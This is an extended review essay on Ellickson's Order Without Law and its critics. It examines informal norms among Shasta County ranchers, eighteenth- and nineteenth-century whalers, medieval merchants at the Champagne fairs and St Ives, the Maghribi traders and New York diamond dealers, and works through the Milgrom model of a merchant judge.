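*Order Without Law* broadens Ellickson's prediction about close-knit groups from wealth to welfare. It predicts that their norms will "maximize the aggregate welfare that members obtain in their workaday affairs with one another" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). Welfare includes leisure, health, status and friendship as well as material wealth. It is measured by what things are worth to an ordinary member, so a norm about noise may be hard on somebody with unusually sensitive ears.

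A close-knit group is one whose members share power and information widely, and it need not be small. The claim covers only "workaday affairs", which excludes the basic rules against murder, theft and enslavement that have to exist before people can trade. It also excludes charity, because giving wealth away doesn't increase total wealth.

The cattle norm fits the prediction because a rancher can usually prevent a trespass more cheaply than his neighbour can, and holding him responsible regardless of fault avoids arguments about whether he was careless. The book predicts the opposite norm for the mid-nineteenth century, when loose cattle were common, crops were rare and barbed wire had not been invented. It would then have been cheaper for the farmer to fence his field than for the rancher to contain his cattle, so the norm would have left an unfenced farmer to bear the loss.

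A broadly sympathetic reviewer at Astral Codex Ten points out that it is easy to defend the hypothesis with a circular argument. Someone might see that neighbours tolerate strays, infer that strays do little harm, and then conclude that tolerating them maximises welfare. A fair test would estimate the harm by looking at behaviour that the norms don't govern, such as how much extra fencing people choose to build, but the book relies mostly on intuitive comparisons between possible rules. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how fast norms improve, so a defender can excuse any wasteful norm by saying that the group is still adapting.

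### The critics

Yngvesson asks whether the close-knit group consisted of all the ranchers, the ranchers and ranchette owners, or everyone who had anything to do with stray cattle. The book gives no population for the study area, and the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten guesses that it was 300 to 1,000 people.

Yngvesson also denies that power was broadly shared among these people. Ranching families had lived in the county for generations and had long-standing ties to its officials, whereas most ranchette owners were newcomers who struggled to find allies. Residents described Ellis, Heinz and others who went to lawyers as "odd ducks", and she thinks the study accepts that description too readily. In her view, their fights were part of how people in the county decided whose way of life would prevail.

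Yngvesson also suggests that some people absorbed their losses because they had little choice. Many American courts treat quarrels between neighbours as "garbage" cases and try to get rid of them, and few people can afford to sue over a few hundred dollars. This is plausible for the poorer ranchette owners, although she gives no example of a Shasta court turning one away. It explains less about the ranchers, who had social standing and friends in office but almost never claimed even on each other's insurance, which would not have required a lawsuit.

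In *Order without Lawyers*, the political scientist John Brigham (1993) objects that Ellickson looks for law only in legal rules and official institutions. Law created the ranchers' land ownership, their forest leases and the county's power to close the range, so in Brigham's view the county's order depended on law even though it did not involve lawyers.

The book concedes much of this. In a passage that Yngvesson quotes, it says that a close-knit group always has "foundational rules, legal or otherwise", which secure its members' basic rights. It also accepts that law and norms can influence each other. In Shasta County the state supplied those foundations, so the study can't show whether neighbours would have respected each other's boundaries if no state had protected their property.

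The historian Peter Karsten's *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden* (1998) offers some evidence from places where government was weaker. It draws on diaries, letters and court records from British settlements in North America, Australia and New Zealand. Some settlers behaved as good neighbours in Shasta County were expected to. John Galbraith, an Ontario farmer, complained in his diary in 1836 about other people's horses and calves in his orchard, and apparently took it no further. In New Zealand, a neighbour's rabbit-killers burned down one of Charles Tripp's huts and killed one of his mules. Tripp offered them the use of his other huts and mules, and asked only that the neighbour share the cost if it happened again.

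Other settlers were less forgiving. In Salem Village in 1692, several people who accused their neighbours of witchcraft told the court about earlier quarrels over stray pigs and hens. In 1842 an Ontario farmer shot a man dead in an argument about cattle. As late as 1903 an Alabama legislator said that shotguns were playing "an important part" in such disputes in his district.

Karsten concludes that the welfare hypothesis predicts behaviour well in mature settlements where neighbours shared a culture, and less well on frontiers. He finds it of little use for dealings between settlers and indigenous peoples such as the Algonquins and the Maori, who had different rules about animals and fences. His examples can't show how common violence was, because killings leave more records than apologies do. Continuing contact was evidently not enough by itself to produce the behaviour the hypothesis predicts,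 since many frontier settlers had adjoining land and could expect to meet again. That holds even if they were not yet close-knit, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue.

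## Whalers and the ownership of contested whales

Unlike ranchers in Shasta County, who could drive to a courthouse, whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often quarrelled thousands of miles from one. One crew might harpoon a whale and lose it when the line broke, then watch another ship's boats kill it. These disputes also involved much more money than the ranchers' did. Ellickson cites court cases that valued single whales at $2,350 and $3,000, roughly three to five times what an average American family earned in a year.

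In *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, the historian Robert Deal describes early Dutch, British, German and Basque whalers fighting over the best Arctic harbours of Spitsbergen, sometimes with weapons, until an agreement in 1619 divided the harbours by nationality. Once ships began hunting in open water, the whales could not be divided that way, yet violence between crews was rare and lawsuits were uncommon.

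### A worldwide fleet from a few towns

Whaling ships worked every ocean but came from very few places. In 1774 more than half of the New England fleet sailed from Nantucket, where most families were related through intermarriage. By 1857 half of all American whaling ships were based in New Bedford, Massachusetts. At the industry's peak, in about 1846, the United States had more than 700 whaling ships and the rest of the world had 230. By 1812, 149 Nantucketers had commanded British whaling ships. A captain who cheated another in the Pacific could therefore expect people at home to hear of it, even if his voyage lasted three years.

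Whalers also met at sea. Two ships that sighted each other would often stop for a "gam", a visit of several hours in which the captains sat together on one ship and the chief mates on the other. They passed on letters, traded supplies and asked where the whales were. From the 1820s, many American crews spent part of each winter in Hawaiian ports.

Whalers needed each other for safety as well as company. A captain off Greenland who profited when a rival misjudged the ice might later need that rival to rescue him from it. In the earlier model, u was low, because a whaler whom the others refused to help would have struggled on his own.

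### Three ways to award a whale

Ellickson identifies three norms that whalers used in different waters.

Under the *fast-fish* norm, a crew owned a whale, dead or alive, for as long as a line or something similar connected it to their boat or ship. If the connection broke, anyone could take the whale. British crews used this norm off Greenland, where they hunted right whales and their close relatives, bowheads. Both species swim slowly and seldom fight, so the line usually held, and the crew that made the difficult first strike usually kept the whale. A dead right whale often sank, and the crew then had to cut the line. The whale floated up again days later, when the ship that killed it might be far away, so the norm let the finder keep it.

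*Iron-holds-the-whale* gave the whale to the crew whose harpoon was first in its body, even if no line still connected it to their boat, as long as they stayed in pursuit and claimed it before another ship began stripping off the blubber. Americans favoured this norm, and Ellickson links it to the sperm whale, which swims faster, dives deeper and fights harder. A crew might have to cut the line to save their boat. Some crews instead tied the line to a drogue, a float that tired the whale and showed where it was. Sperm whales also travel in schools, so crews did better to strike one and hurry on to the next. A crew that killed a whale but could not collect it at once could plant a small flag called a waif in the body, which gave them a reasonable time to return.

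Sometimes whalers split ownership. Around the Galápagos Islands, a crew that had attached a drogue to a sperm whale shared the whale equally with the crew that finally caught it. On Cape Cod, whalers shot finback whales with exploding lances, and the bodies sank and washed ashore days later. Whoever found one on the beach got a small reward, and the whaler who had killed it kept the rest.

Suppose ship A's crew harpoons a sperm whale worth $2,400, using a line with a drogue attached, and ship B's crew then kills it. Who owns the whale depends on which norm applies and on whether A's crew kept up the chase and claimed the whale in time.

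| Norm | A is still chasing the whale | A has left it to chase another |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish | B gets $2,400 | B gets $2,400 |
| Iron-holds-the-whale | A gets $2,400 | B gets $2,400 |
| Galápagos halves | $1,200 each | $1,200 each |

The halves norm suits a large school, because the first ship can slow down as many whales as possible and leave later arrivals to kill them. The other two norms differ in how they treat a broken line. Under the fast-fish norm, the first striker keeps the whale only if his line holds. That works well for him if lines hold nine times in ten. If they hold only half the time, he often does the dangerous work for nothing, and his rivals benefit from waiting for his line to break.

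Ellickson also considers rules that he thinks whalers never adopted. If the whale had always belonged to whoever held the carcass, a ship could have waited for another to do the work and then pulled the whale away with a stronger line. Giving the whole whale to the crew that killed it would have caused arguments about which wound was fatal and left crews no reason to inflict the earlier ones. Giving it to the first crew to lower a boat would have encouraged crews to launch too soon. One historian reports such an agreement in the western Arctic, but Ellickson points out that the evidence is an old man's memory of a voyage he made at fifteen. Ellickson also rules out giving the whale to the first crew with a "reasonable prospect" of catching it, because people could argue endlessly about who met that standard.

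All three norms that whalers used rewarded the first strike, let others recover abandoned whales and made it fairly clear when a claim to a whale began and ended. Ellickson takes this as support for his prediction that close-knit groups develop wealth-maximising norms. He admits that he is explaining the norms after the fact, and that whalers varied them by hunting ground, although his reasoning suggests they would vary them by species.

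### What the archives show

Deal agrees that whalers were close-knit and settled nearly all their disputes peacefully, but he explains this differently. He starts with the sperm whale. A geography book of 1778–79 reports that when a whale broke free off Greenland and another ship caught it, the second crew returned it to the first, whose mark was on the harpoon. So some whalers were already following iron-holds-the-whale while hunting slow bowheads. According to the abstract of *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* (2009), Americans did the same in the North Atlantic by the mid-eighteenth century, and kept the norm when they moved on to sperm whales.

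Deal also found a version of the "reasonable prospect" rule. The Scottish jurist Viscount Stair wrote in 1681 that if a Greenland crew was alone in pursuing a whale and would probably have reached it, the crew could claim it from a ship that intervened.

In *Addison v. Row*, a Scottish court awarded the first ship a whale that had broken free, because the ship's crew were still pursuing it. The House of Lords reversed the decision in 1794 and declared the fast-fish rule settled. Iron-holds-the-whale seems to have died out off Greenland after 1800. Deal does not attribute this entirely to the judges, and suggests in *Laws of Honour* (2010) that the norm was probably a minority practice that might have disappeared anyway.

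A laboratory experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the type of whale determined the norm. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) reports on 144 students, in 24 groups of six, who hunted circles on a computer screen. Each circle was worth a dollar, but if two students caught the same one they got only 25 cents each. Students could pay extra for a harpoon that marked a circle with their own colour. Some sessions had slower, easier prey and others faster prey that often escaped. Changing the prey produced different rules only if the group's members were also "civil minded". Students who play together for little more than an hour are a poor substitute for captains with lifelong ties, but the result suggests that a rule does not appear just because it would be useful.

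Deal's best evidence about how whalers behaved at sea is the logbook of William Scoresby, captain of the *Resolution*. On 21 July 1812, near Spitsbergen, Scoresby sent his boats to help another ship, the *John*, catch a whale it had harpooned. The *John*'s harpoon came out, and the *Resolution*'s crew then harpooned and took the whale.

The fast-fish norm plainly gave the whale to the *Resolution*, and its crew insisted on keeping it. Scoresby accepted their legal right, but thought the whale belonged to the *John* by the "laws of honour", because his boats had gone out to help. His men replied that the *John*'s crew had fallen behind and would never have caught it. That should not have mattered under the fast-fish norm, though it would have under iron-holds-the-whale.

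The captain of the *John* was Scoresby's father. Scoresby went aboard and proposed splitting the whale. His father seemed to agree, then lost his temper and threatened to enforce his claim back in England. The *Resolution*'s crew stripped the blubber, and the dispute never reached a court. Few whaling disputes were also family quarrels, so this one may be unusual, but everyone involved knew the norm and it did not settle the argument.

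Court reports make whalers' customs look more settled than they may have been. In *Swift v. Gifford* (1872), both sides stipulated that New England whalers had uniformly followed iron-holds-the-whale for as long as the oldest captains could remember, which even Ellickson doubted. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, Deal (2011) examined the trial records of that case and of *Heppingstone v. Mammen*, an 1863 case in Hawaii, and found no settled norm in the Hawaiian testimony. He argues that judges wanted a clear custom to apply and largely invented one, which later scholars mistook for the whalers' own.

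Captains at sea also reached agreement by pressuring and sometimes physically intimidating each other, and by asking the captains of nearby ships to arbitrate. Angela Fernandez explains in a review of Deal's work excerpted in Environment, Law, and History's *Property in whales* (2017) that when whales were plentiful, it was often best to split the whale equally and hunt the next one. Deal thinks captains preferred vague standards because these left room for compromise.

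If he is right, a group can keep the peace without agreeing on exact rules. That lends some support to the case for informal order, but it also makes the order harder to assess. Under a vague standard, outsiders and even members may be unable to tell whether someone has breached it or just driven a hard bargain.

### The lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk

Ellickson counts five reported American cases over the ownership of whales at sea, including the Hawaiian one. All five arose in the Sea of Okhotsk, a minor bowhead ground off Siberia that whalers used only from 1848 to 1870. Four concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, and the report of the fifth, *Swift v. Gifford*, does not give the year.

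Ellickson goes too far in inferring that American whalers had managed without American courts for more than a century before that. Deal found that colonial courts also heard disputes over whales, but nobody printed their opinions. The nineteenth-century record does look remarkably thin.

Why did the lawsuits start there and then? Ellickson offers two tentative explanations:

- **The wrong norm for the whale.** Bowheads are fairly passive, so the fast-fish norm may have suited them better, and Americans used to hunting sperm whales may have had trouble switching.
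- **A declining industry.** American whaling began to shrink in the 1850s, and the Civil War then devastated it. Captains who expected few further dealings had less reason to keep faith. In two of the cases both ships even came from New Bedford.

Deal rejects both explanations, according to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Deal on Collapsing Customs in the Whaling Industry* (2012). Many of the same whalers, with the same habits and in the same declining industry, hunted bowheads in the western Arctic during the same period without ending up in court. Deal instead blames local conditions in the Okhotsk, where ice, tides and a shortage of bowheads made seasons swing between very good and very poor. Returns in the western Arctic were fairly steady.

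His explanation has problems too. As he acknowledges, most bad seasons produced no lawsuits, and *Taber v. Jenny* arose in 1852, possibly the best season the Okhotsk fishery ever had. That date also counts against Ellickson's second explanation, since the American fleet had peaked only about six years earlier.

The cases also differed from one another. In *Taber v. Jenny* and one other case, a crew cut up a whale that another crew had anchored and flagged the day before, which looks like a plain breach of whalers' norms. In the Hawaiian case, the *Richmond*'s crew killed a whale that the *Oregon*'s crew had badly wounded and were about to lose. The *Richmond*'s crew handed it over and asked for half. The *Oregon*'s captain refused, and the court awarded each side half. The cases are too few and too different to show that whalers sued because they expected the industry to end.

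### Overwhaling

None of the three norms limited how many whales anyone killed. Whalers set no quotas and did not protect young or female whales, and they depleted one hunting ground after another until they had to sail to more and more remote seas. In *The Law of the Whale Hunt*, Deal discusses the criticism of the legal scholar R. Brent Walton, who called this suicide for the sake of short-term gain.

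Ellickson gives two possible reasons why whalers allowed whales to be depleted. First, a workable quota would have required a good understanding of how whales breed and an international system for monitoring catches. He concedes that a trade association or a legal system would probably do this better than informal norms. Second, depletion may have suited the New Englanders if they feared that whalers from Japan or the American South would enter the trade. They may then have done best to take as many whales as possible first, leaving fewer for everyone who came later.

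He offers no evidence that New Englanders reasoned this way, and both explanations assume that whalers saw the danger. Deal thinks that most of them did not before about 1850. They believed whales could not die out, and when whales became scarce, they assumed the animals had retreated to other waters. By the time they recognised the damage, coal oil and petroleum had taken over the market, and whalers had little reason to preserve the stock for an industry that was ending.

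## Medieval merchant courts and the Champagne fairs

A whaling captain who cheated another could expect people in Nantucket or New Bedford to hear about it, but medieval merchants who traded across Europe shared no home port. A Florentine might buy cloth from a Fleming he had never met and would never meet again. According to a well-known account, these merchants still kept each other honest without a state by running their own courts under their own law. If that is right, informal order can extend to strangers, which the cases of the ranchers and whalers don't show.

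### The received story

Lawyers call this law the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*. Benson (2010) says that only private parties produced it, judged disputes under it and enforced it, and that by about 1100 it governed nearly all trade in Europe and the Middle East. A merchant who defied a judgment would soon be out of business, because the others would stop dealing with him.

Levin Goldschmidt, a nineteenth-century German lawyer, gave the story its classic form. Sachs (2002), in *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, traces how people with political aims have used the story. In seventeenth-century England, it helped lawyers trained in Roman law claim more cases for their courts. Around 2000, it served as a model for people who wanted a single law for the Internet, independent of any country.

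Milgrom and colleagues accepted much of this history but saw a puzzle in it. If a merchant sells bad cloth at a fair and leaves before the buyer notices, the buyer can get a judgment against him, but nobody can collect it. If the other merchants are willing to boycott the seller, they don't seem to need a court, and if they aren't, the court seems useless. Milgrom and colleagues answer that merchants may be willing to boycott a cheat but not know who he is, and a court can tell them.

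### Strangers who never meet twice

In Theorem 1, described earlier, traders stay honest if each knows how his partner behaved in the previous round. Milgrom and colleagues next drop that assumption. They borrow the economist Robert Townsend's way of pairing traders, which resembles two endless lines of people walking in opposite directions along a road. Each trader deals with whoever is opposite him, walks on, and never meets that person again. Nobody he cheats can affect, even indirectly, the people he meets later.

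In this situation, every trader cheats at every opportunity, however patient he is (Theorem 2). His future earnings don't depend on what he does today, so he takes the higher payoff, which always comes from cheating. Setting the chance of detection, q, to zero in the earlier formula gives the same result, because the required discount factor rises to 1.

Townsend's road is an extreme case. Milgrom and colleagues mention Kandori's finding that when traders are paired in some other ways, honesty can survive even if nobody knows anything about anyone else's past. But Kandori thought even a minor disturbance would make such honesty collapse.

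### A judge who keeps a record

The next step is to add a judge. He has no police and cannot seize goods. He can only hear complaints, award damages and keep a list of people who have not paid them. Each round now has six stages:

1. **Query.** Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. **Trade.** The two play the prisoner's dilemma, as before.
3. **Appeal.** Either trader may pay C to complain that the other cheated, but only if he made a query at the first stage.
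4. **Judgment.** The judge always discovers the truth. If the complainant was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards the complainant J.
5. **Payment.** The cheat may pay, which costs him f(J), or refuse, which costs him nothing for now.
6. **Record.** The judge enters any unpaid judgment permanently in his records.

The cost of paying, f(J), is at least J and may be more. For example, a merchant whose wealth is in land or family connections might have to give up a lot to raise a little cash.

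The traders' strategy is to make a query every round unless they have an unpaid judgment. If both traders have made queries and have clean records, they deal honestly. Otherwise they cheat, which Milgrom and colleagues interpret as refusing to trade. Victims appeal, and a cheat pays the judgment unless he already has another unpaid one.

Theorem 3 says that nobody gains by departing from this strategy, provided everyone else follows it, if and only if

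(1 − Q)d/(1 − d) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[T − 1, f(C)].

(The original has δ for the discount factor, d, and α for the payoff to a lone cheat, T.)

The left-hand side is the value of a clean record. An honest trader earns 1 per round and spends Q on the query, so he keeps 1 − Q. From the next round onwards, that income is worth (1 − Q)(d + d² + …), or (1 − Q)d/(1 − d). A trader who refuses to pay a judgment loses all of it because nobody will trade with him again. A trader therefore pays only if f(J) is no greater than this amount.

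An honest trader gets 1 from the deal, while a cheat gets T and then has to pay f(J). The extra gain from cheating is T − 1, so cheating is not worthwhile if f(J) is at least that much.

The last term, f(C), comes from the victim's decision whether to appeal. He will appeal only if the award covers the cost of appealing, so J must be at least C. Since a bigger judgment always costs more to pay, this is the same as requiring f(J) to be at least f(C). If victims don't appeal, the judge never learns who the cheats are.

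The penalty must therefore be large enough to deter cheating and make complaints worthwhile, but small enough that a cheat would rather pay it than give up trading.

The rule that only traders who made a query can appeal deals with part of the second-order problem, which is that people leave enforcement to others. A merchant who checks a stranger's record helps deter that stranger from cheating other people, but nobody he meets later will know whether he checked, so they can't punish him for not doing so. He checks to protect himself, because a trader who skips the query gets cheated in that round and can't appeal. Self-interest also sustains the boycott. Everyone expects a trader with an unpaid judgment to cheat, so nobody gains by dealing honestly with him.

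How patient must the traders be? If appeals are cheap enough for T − 1 to be the larger of the two terms on the right, a suitable penalty exists when (1 − Q)d ≥ (T − 1)(1 − d). Collecting the terms in d gives

d ≥ (T − 1)/(T − 1 + 1 − Q).

This is the earlier formula for imperfect detection with 1 − Q in place of q. A query fee that takes a quarter of the profit from honest trade therefore raises the threshold as much as failing to catch one breach in four. If queries are free, the threshold falls to (T − 1)/T, the same as for two traders who deal only with each other, so an accurate record can make strangers as reliable as permanent partners.

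### The hardest example

Milgrom and colleagues list three sets of values that satisfy the condition. In the last set, cheating pays seven times as much as honesty (T = 7). A query costs a third of the profit from an honest deal (Q = 1/3), an appeal costs three times that profit (C = 3), and half of any assets transferred to pay a judgment are lost. The discount factor is 0.9.

The value of a clean record is then 2/3 × 0.9/0.1, which is 6. The extra gain from cheating is 7 − 1, also 6. Since half of any transfer is lost, f(C) is 3/0.5, which is 6. All three are equal, so f(J) must be exactly 6.

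The table gives the judgment, J, as 6, but the example works only if the judgment is 3 and paying it costs the cheat 6. If the judgment were 6, paying it would cost him 12, more than the 6 that a clean record is worth to him. He would refuse, and a victim who foresaw this would not appeal.

The example shows that the system can work under harsh conditions, but a slightly higher query fee or a slightly lower discount factor would make it fail. The system deters cheating here but doesn't compensate the victim. He receives 3, which is exactly what he spent on the appeal, and bears the original loss himself.

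### Corrupt judges and rival markets

Theorem 3 assumes an honest judge who makes no mistakes. Milgrom and colleagues then consider a judge who demands bribes from honest traders and threatens to report falsely that they have unpaid judgments. Theorem 4 shows that traders may be able to resist, provided everyone expects that a trader who pays one bribe will face demands for more in every later round.

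A trader who refuses loses this round's deal but keeps a future worth (1 − Q)d/(1 − d). A trader who pays has no future worth protecting, so he might as well cheat now and collect T − Q, minus the bribe. He is sure to refuse even a tiny bribe only if the future is worth at least T − Q. In the table's last row, the future is worth 6 and T − Q is 6⅔, so the judge could extort small bribes. Raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.91 would prevent this.

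A harder problem arises when a trader with an unpaid judgment bribes the judge to hide it. Both gain, but they harm strangers who rely on the record. Milgrom and colleagues think this is the most difficult kind of corruption to deter, and they offer no solution.

The model also has only one market. They count this as a weakness, because a merchant who cheated in one place might keep trading in another where nobody had heard about it. In the earlier notation, his outside income, u, would be high. They suggest that this hurt the smaller fairs competing with Champagne's, because a merchant could cheat at one of them and then return to Champagne, where he was still welcome. But they concede that their model can't explain how news of his dishonesty would travel between markets.

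### Who ran the Champagne fairs

The counts of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, governed almost independently until the French crown took over the county in 1285. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns: Troyes, Provins, Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube. Traders from Flanders and France sold cloth and wool there to Italians and Provençals, who brought spices and luxuries. For much of the thirteenth century, the fairs were the most important international market in Europe.

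In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, the economists Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the historical evidence and found no private judges. Milgrom and colleagues had taken the fair-wardens for private judges, but the wardens were officials whom the counts had appointed since the 1170s. By the 1220s they were running a court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal their decisions to a higher court, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306 when the wardens dismissed his claim for payment.

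Merchants also had a choice of other public courts. The counts ran courts at four levels, and some towns ran their own. In Provins, a priory had jurisdiction over the whole town for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and its court was so popular that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day. The town courts depended on fees for their regular income, so they had good reason to treat foreigners well. The fairs may therefore have had something like a market in judges, although all the judges had public authority.

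The counts protected merchants on the road too. In 1148 a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins, and Count Thibault II demanded that the regent of France have them compensated. When another nobleman seized merchants' goods the next year, the count offered military help to punish him. In the 1240s Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants travelling to the fairs. The count at the time threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation.

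Milgrom and colleagues had conceded some of this. They wrote that a judge might be a local official, that a lord could appoint judges and tax transactions, and that the fair's authorities would jail a merchant they caught cheating. They were mainly interested in disputes that came to light after the merchants had gone home, when nobody at the fair could punish them.

There is no evidence that anyone used bans from the Champagne fairs to enforce merchants' contracts before about 1260. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the public courts were important even then, and that they may explain why merchants paid their debts. A debtor who absconded could avoid the courts only by staying away from Champagne for good, so he had good reason to pay if the trade he would lose was worth more than the debt. This explanation is very close to the left-hand side of Theorem 3, in which a cheat pays because access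 to future trade is worth more than the judgment.

This criticism doesn't refute the theorem's logic. In principle, a merchant or a count's official can keep strangers honest just by keeping an accurate record. But the Champagne fairs don't show that anyone did so without a ruler, because the people who kept the records there also had a prison. Reputation probably mattered too, as Edwards and Ogilvie accept, but nobody can say how much it would have mattered without the courts.

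### How the fairs declined

The fairs' decline shows the disadvantage of relying on a ruler. The counts earned a large income from the fairs, so they looked after them. Philip IV of France, who took over in 1285, was more interested in raising money for his government and his wars. In 1291 his officials arrested Italian merchants throughout France and released them when they agreed to pay large sums. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, they arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the king's benefit. In 1303 he banned exports of wool and cloth.

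Edwards and Ogilvie report that taxes from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 in about 1310. New taxes introduced between 1292 and 1296 may have inflated the 1296 figure, but the same fairs had yielded 5,800 livres in about 1275. They reject several other explanations for the decline because the timing is wrong. Italian cloth production, for example, did not change much until the 1320s. They accept that war elsewhere in Europe later made the decline irreversible.

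The counts were in a kind of repeated game with the merchants, since a count who robbed them would have lost their business. The king was in the same position, but he had a war to pay for and took the money anyway. No court could stop him, so the merchants' only remedy was to trade somewhere else, such as Bruges.

### Community responsibility

The economist Avner Greif has a different explanation for how medieval strangers could trust each other, which he calls the community responsibility system. It involves local courts that favour their own citizens. Suppose a merchant from Florence defaults on a debt to a merchant from London. The Londoner complains to the court in Florence. If it does nothing, the London court seizes the goods of any Florentines it can find. These Florentines have done nothing wrong, but they now have a strong interest in making their court deal with the debtor.

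The advantage is that communities outlast merchants. The two merchants may never meet again, but Florence and London will go on trading for generations. In repeated-game terms, the discount factor is low between individual merchants but high between cities.

Greif considers the Champagne fairs a prime example because, he argues, the authorities there gave up jurisdiction over visitors and left each merchant to the law of his own community. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this. Merchants had been coming to the fairs for about sixty years before any group had a consul, an official who represented its members and sometimes judged their disputes. Only Italians and Provençals ever had consuls, who could judge only disputes within their own group. A charter of 1245 exempted certain merchants from the wardens' court but placed them under the count's personal jurisdiction.

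After about 1260 the wardens used a form of collective punishment. If a debtor had left Champagne, they wrote to the authorities wherever he was and asked them to make him pay. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban all of that place's merchants from the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this was a public procedure directed at courts, and that merchant communities had nothing to do with it. In their best example, the wardens pursued a Florentine in London for a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor heard his side and decided he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London rather than those of Florence.

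This counts against the idea that the punishment targeted the debtor's own community, but it supports another part of Greif's argument, that one court can pressure another by threatening people who have trade to lose. If the threat worked, it did so without a common ruler over Champagne and London.

The wardens' procedure for collecting debts often didn't work very well. In one case, the London authorities put the wardens off from 1293 to 1300. Between 1296 and 1298, the Florentine authorities told the wardens they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. The wardens were also slow to impose a ban, because punishing innocent merchants could drive trade away. But creditors paid for the procedure, so they must have thought it had some chance of success.

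### One law or many local customs?

If merchants had their own law throughout Europe, it should appear in the records of a large international fair. In the thirteenth century, the village of St Ives in Huntingdonshire held one of the biggest fairs in England, with visitors from as far away as Italy. Fourteen of its court's annual rolls survive from between 1270 and 1324, and they are the fullest records left by any English fair of the time.

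Sachs found that the court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey. In 1110, King Henry I had granted the abbey the right to hold the fair. The abbot appointed the court's officers and kept the fines. His men seized the goods of defendants who failed to appear and jailed others. Merchants helped decide cases, but unfree peasants did the same in their manor courts, so the merchants' role is little evidence that the court was independent.

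In a case the court heard in 1293, William of Abingdon sued William Martin for £11 on behalf of a London cloth merchant. Two days later Martin produced a document, almost certainly forged, in which the Londoner confirmed that Martin had paid. Martin argued that only the Londoner was entitled to challenge it. The court agreed, let Martin go and fined the plaintiff for making a false claim. Sachs infers that the court had rules and that Martin knew them well enough to exploit them. The case fits poorly with the idea that merchant courts set formalities aside in the interests of fair dealing.

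People at St Ives seem to have used "law merchant" to mean a mixture of local custom and general notions of fairness. *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005), the article that grew out of this research, adds that commercial customs and laws differed considerably between towns and fairs. Merchants still often sued in these local courts, despite the courts' formal procedures and traditional methods of proof, according to the abstract of Sachs's later essay, *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2012).

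The legal historian Emily Kadens reaches similar conclusions about medieval trade more generally. In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), she accepts that merchants had their own customs but argues that these depended on police power that did not come from custom, and that they might well have failed without it. She later called the usual story a myth in *The Medieval Law Merchant* and argued that merchants had little need for a special law. For example, a foreigner who did not know a town's customs could hire a local broker who did.

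Sachs and Kadens dispute two independent claims, that medieval merchants shared a uniform law and that they kept order without a state. Local variation refutes only the first, because merchants in each town could still have enforced their own rules. The evidence about who appointed the officers and who owned the jail is more damaging to the second. Sachs's detailed evidence comes from one English fair, but Edwards and Ogilvie found much the same in Champagne.

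### The Maghribi traders

The best medieval case for enforcement through reputation may be the Maghribi traders, an earlier group of Jewish merchants who did business between Egypt, North Africa and Sicily in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Old Cairo kept them in a storeroom. A merchant would often send goods to an agent in a distant port to sell on his behalf. The agent could easily lie about the price or blame a loss on damage at sea.

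Greif argued in 1989 that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members employed one another as agents and spread news of cheating by letter. If an agent cheated one member, none of the others would hire him.

Greif also explained why merchants who had not been cheated would join in the boycott. An agent stays honest partly because he would lose future work by cheating. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. In this model, merchants boycott a cheat out of self-interest, because an agent with a good name is cheaper to hire. This avoids the second-order problem.

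Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account too, in a separate 2012 article. They re-examined the letters Greif had cited and concluded that none showed a coalition at work. In their view, reputation mattered to the traders, but they used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents and did not punish cheats as a group. Greif replied that year that Edwards and Ogilvie had misread documents and counted lawsuits unrelated to long-distance trade. He maintained that the courts played only a marginal part in keeping agents honest.

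The dispute is hard to settle because both sides have to interpret the scarcity of boycotts and lawsuits. Greif's theory predicts few boycotts, since agents who fear a boycott don't cheat, but there would also be few if the coalition never existed. A shortage of lawsuits could mean either that merchants did without the courts or that the threat of a lawsuit was usually enough. The letters do show that traders worried about their reputations, but it remains in doubt whether a whole community would drop an agent who cheated. This matters because an agent has much less to lose if his reputation matters only to his current employer.

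## Diamond traders and their private courts

Diamond dealers today run a risk similar to the one the Maghribi traders took in trusting their agents, and they have talked to researchers about it. *Opting Out of the Legal System*, by the law professor Lisa Bernstein (1992), uses interviews, club rules and court cases to explain how dealers in New York traded valuable stones on a handshake and hardly ever sued each other.

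### Why courts suit this trade badly

When Bernstein wrote, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough (uncut) diamonds. Ten times a year it offered boxes of them in London to 150 to 200 dealers, called sightholders, at prices they could not negotiate. A sightholder had to pay within seven days, but needed three or four months to sort, cut, polish and sell the stones. Smaller dealers faced the same delay and found it harder to borrow from banks. Sellers therefore gave buyers credit, usually by handing over stones and waiting 30 or 60 days for payment.

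A buyer on credit leaves with diamonds he has not paid for, and they may fit in his pocket. Barak Richman, a law professor at Duke, thinks this is the main reason courts are of little use. He points out in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* that diamonds are valuable everywhere and almost impossible to trace, so a buyer who refuses to pay can take them to another country and live on the proceeds.

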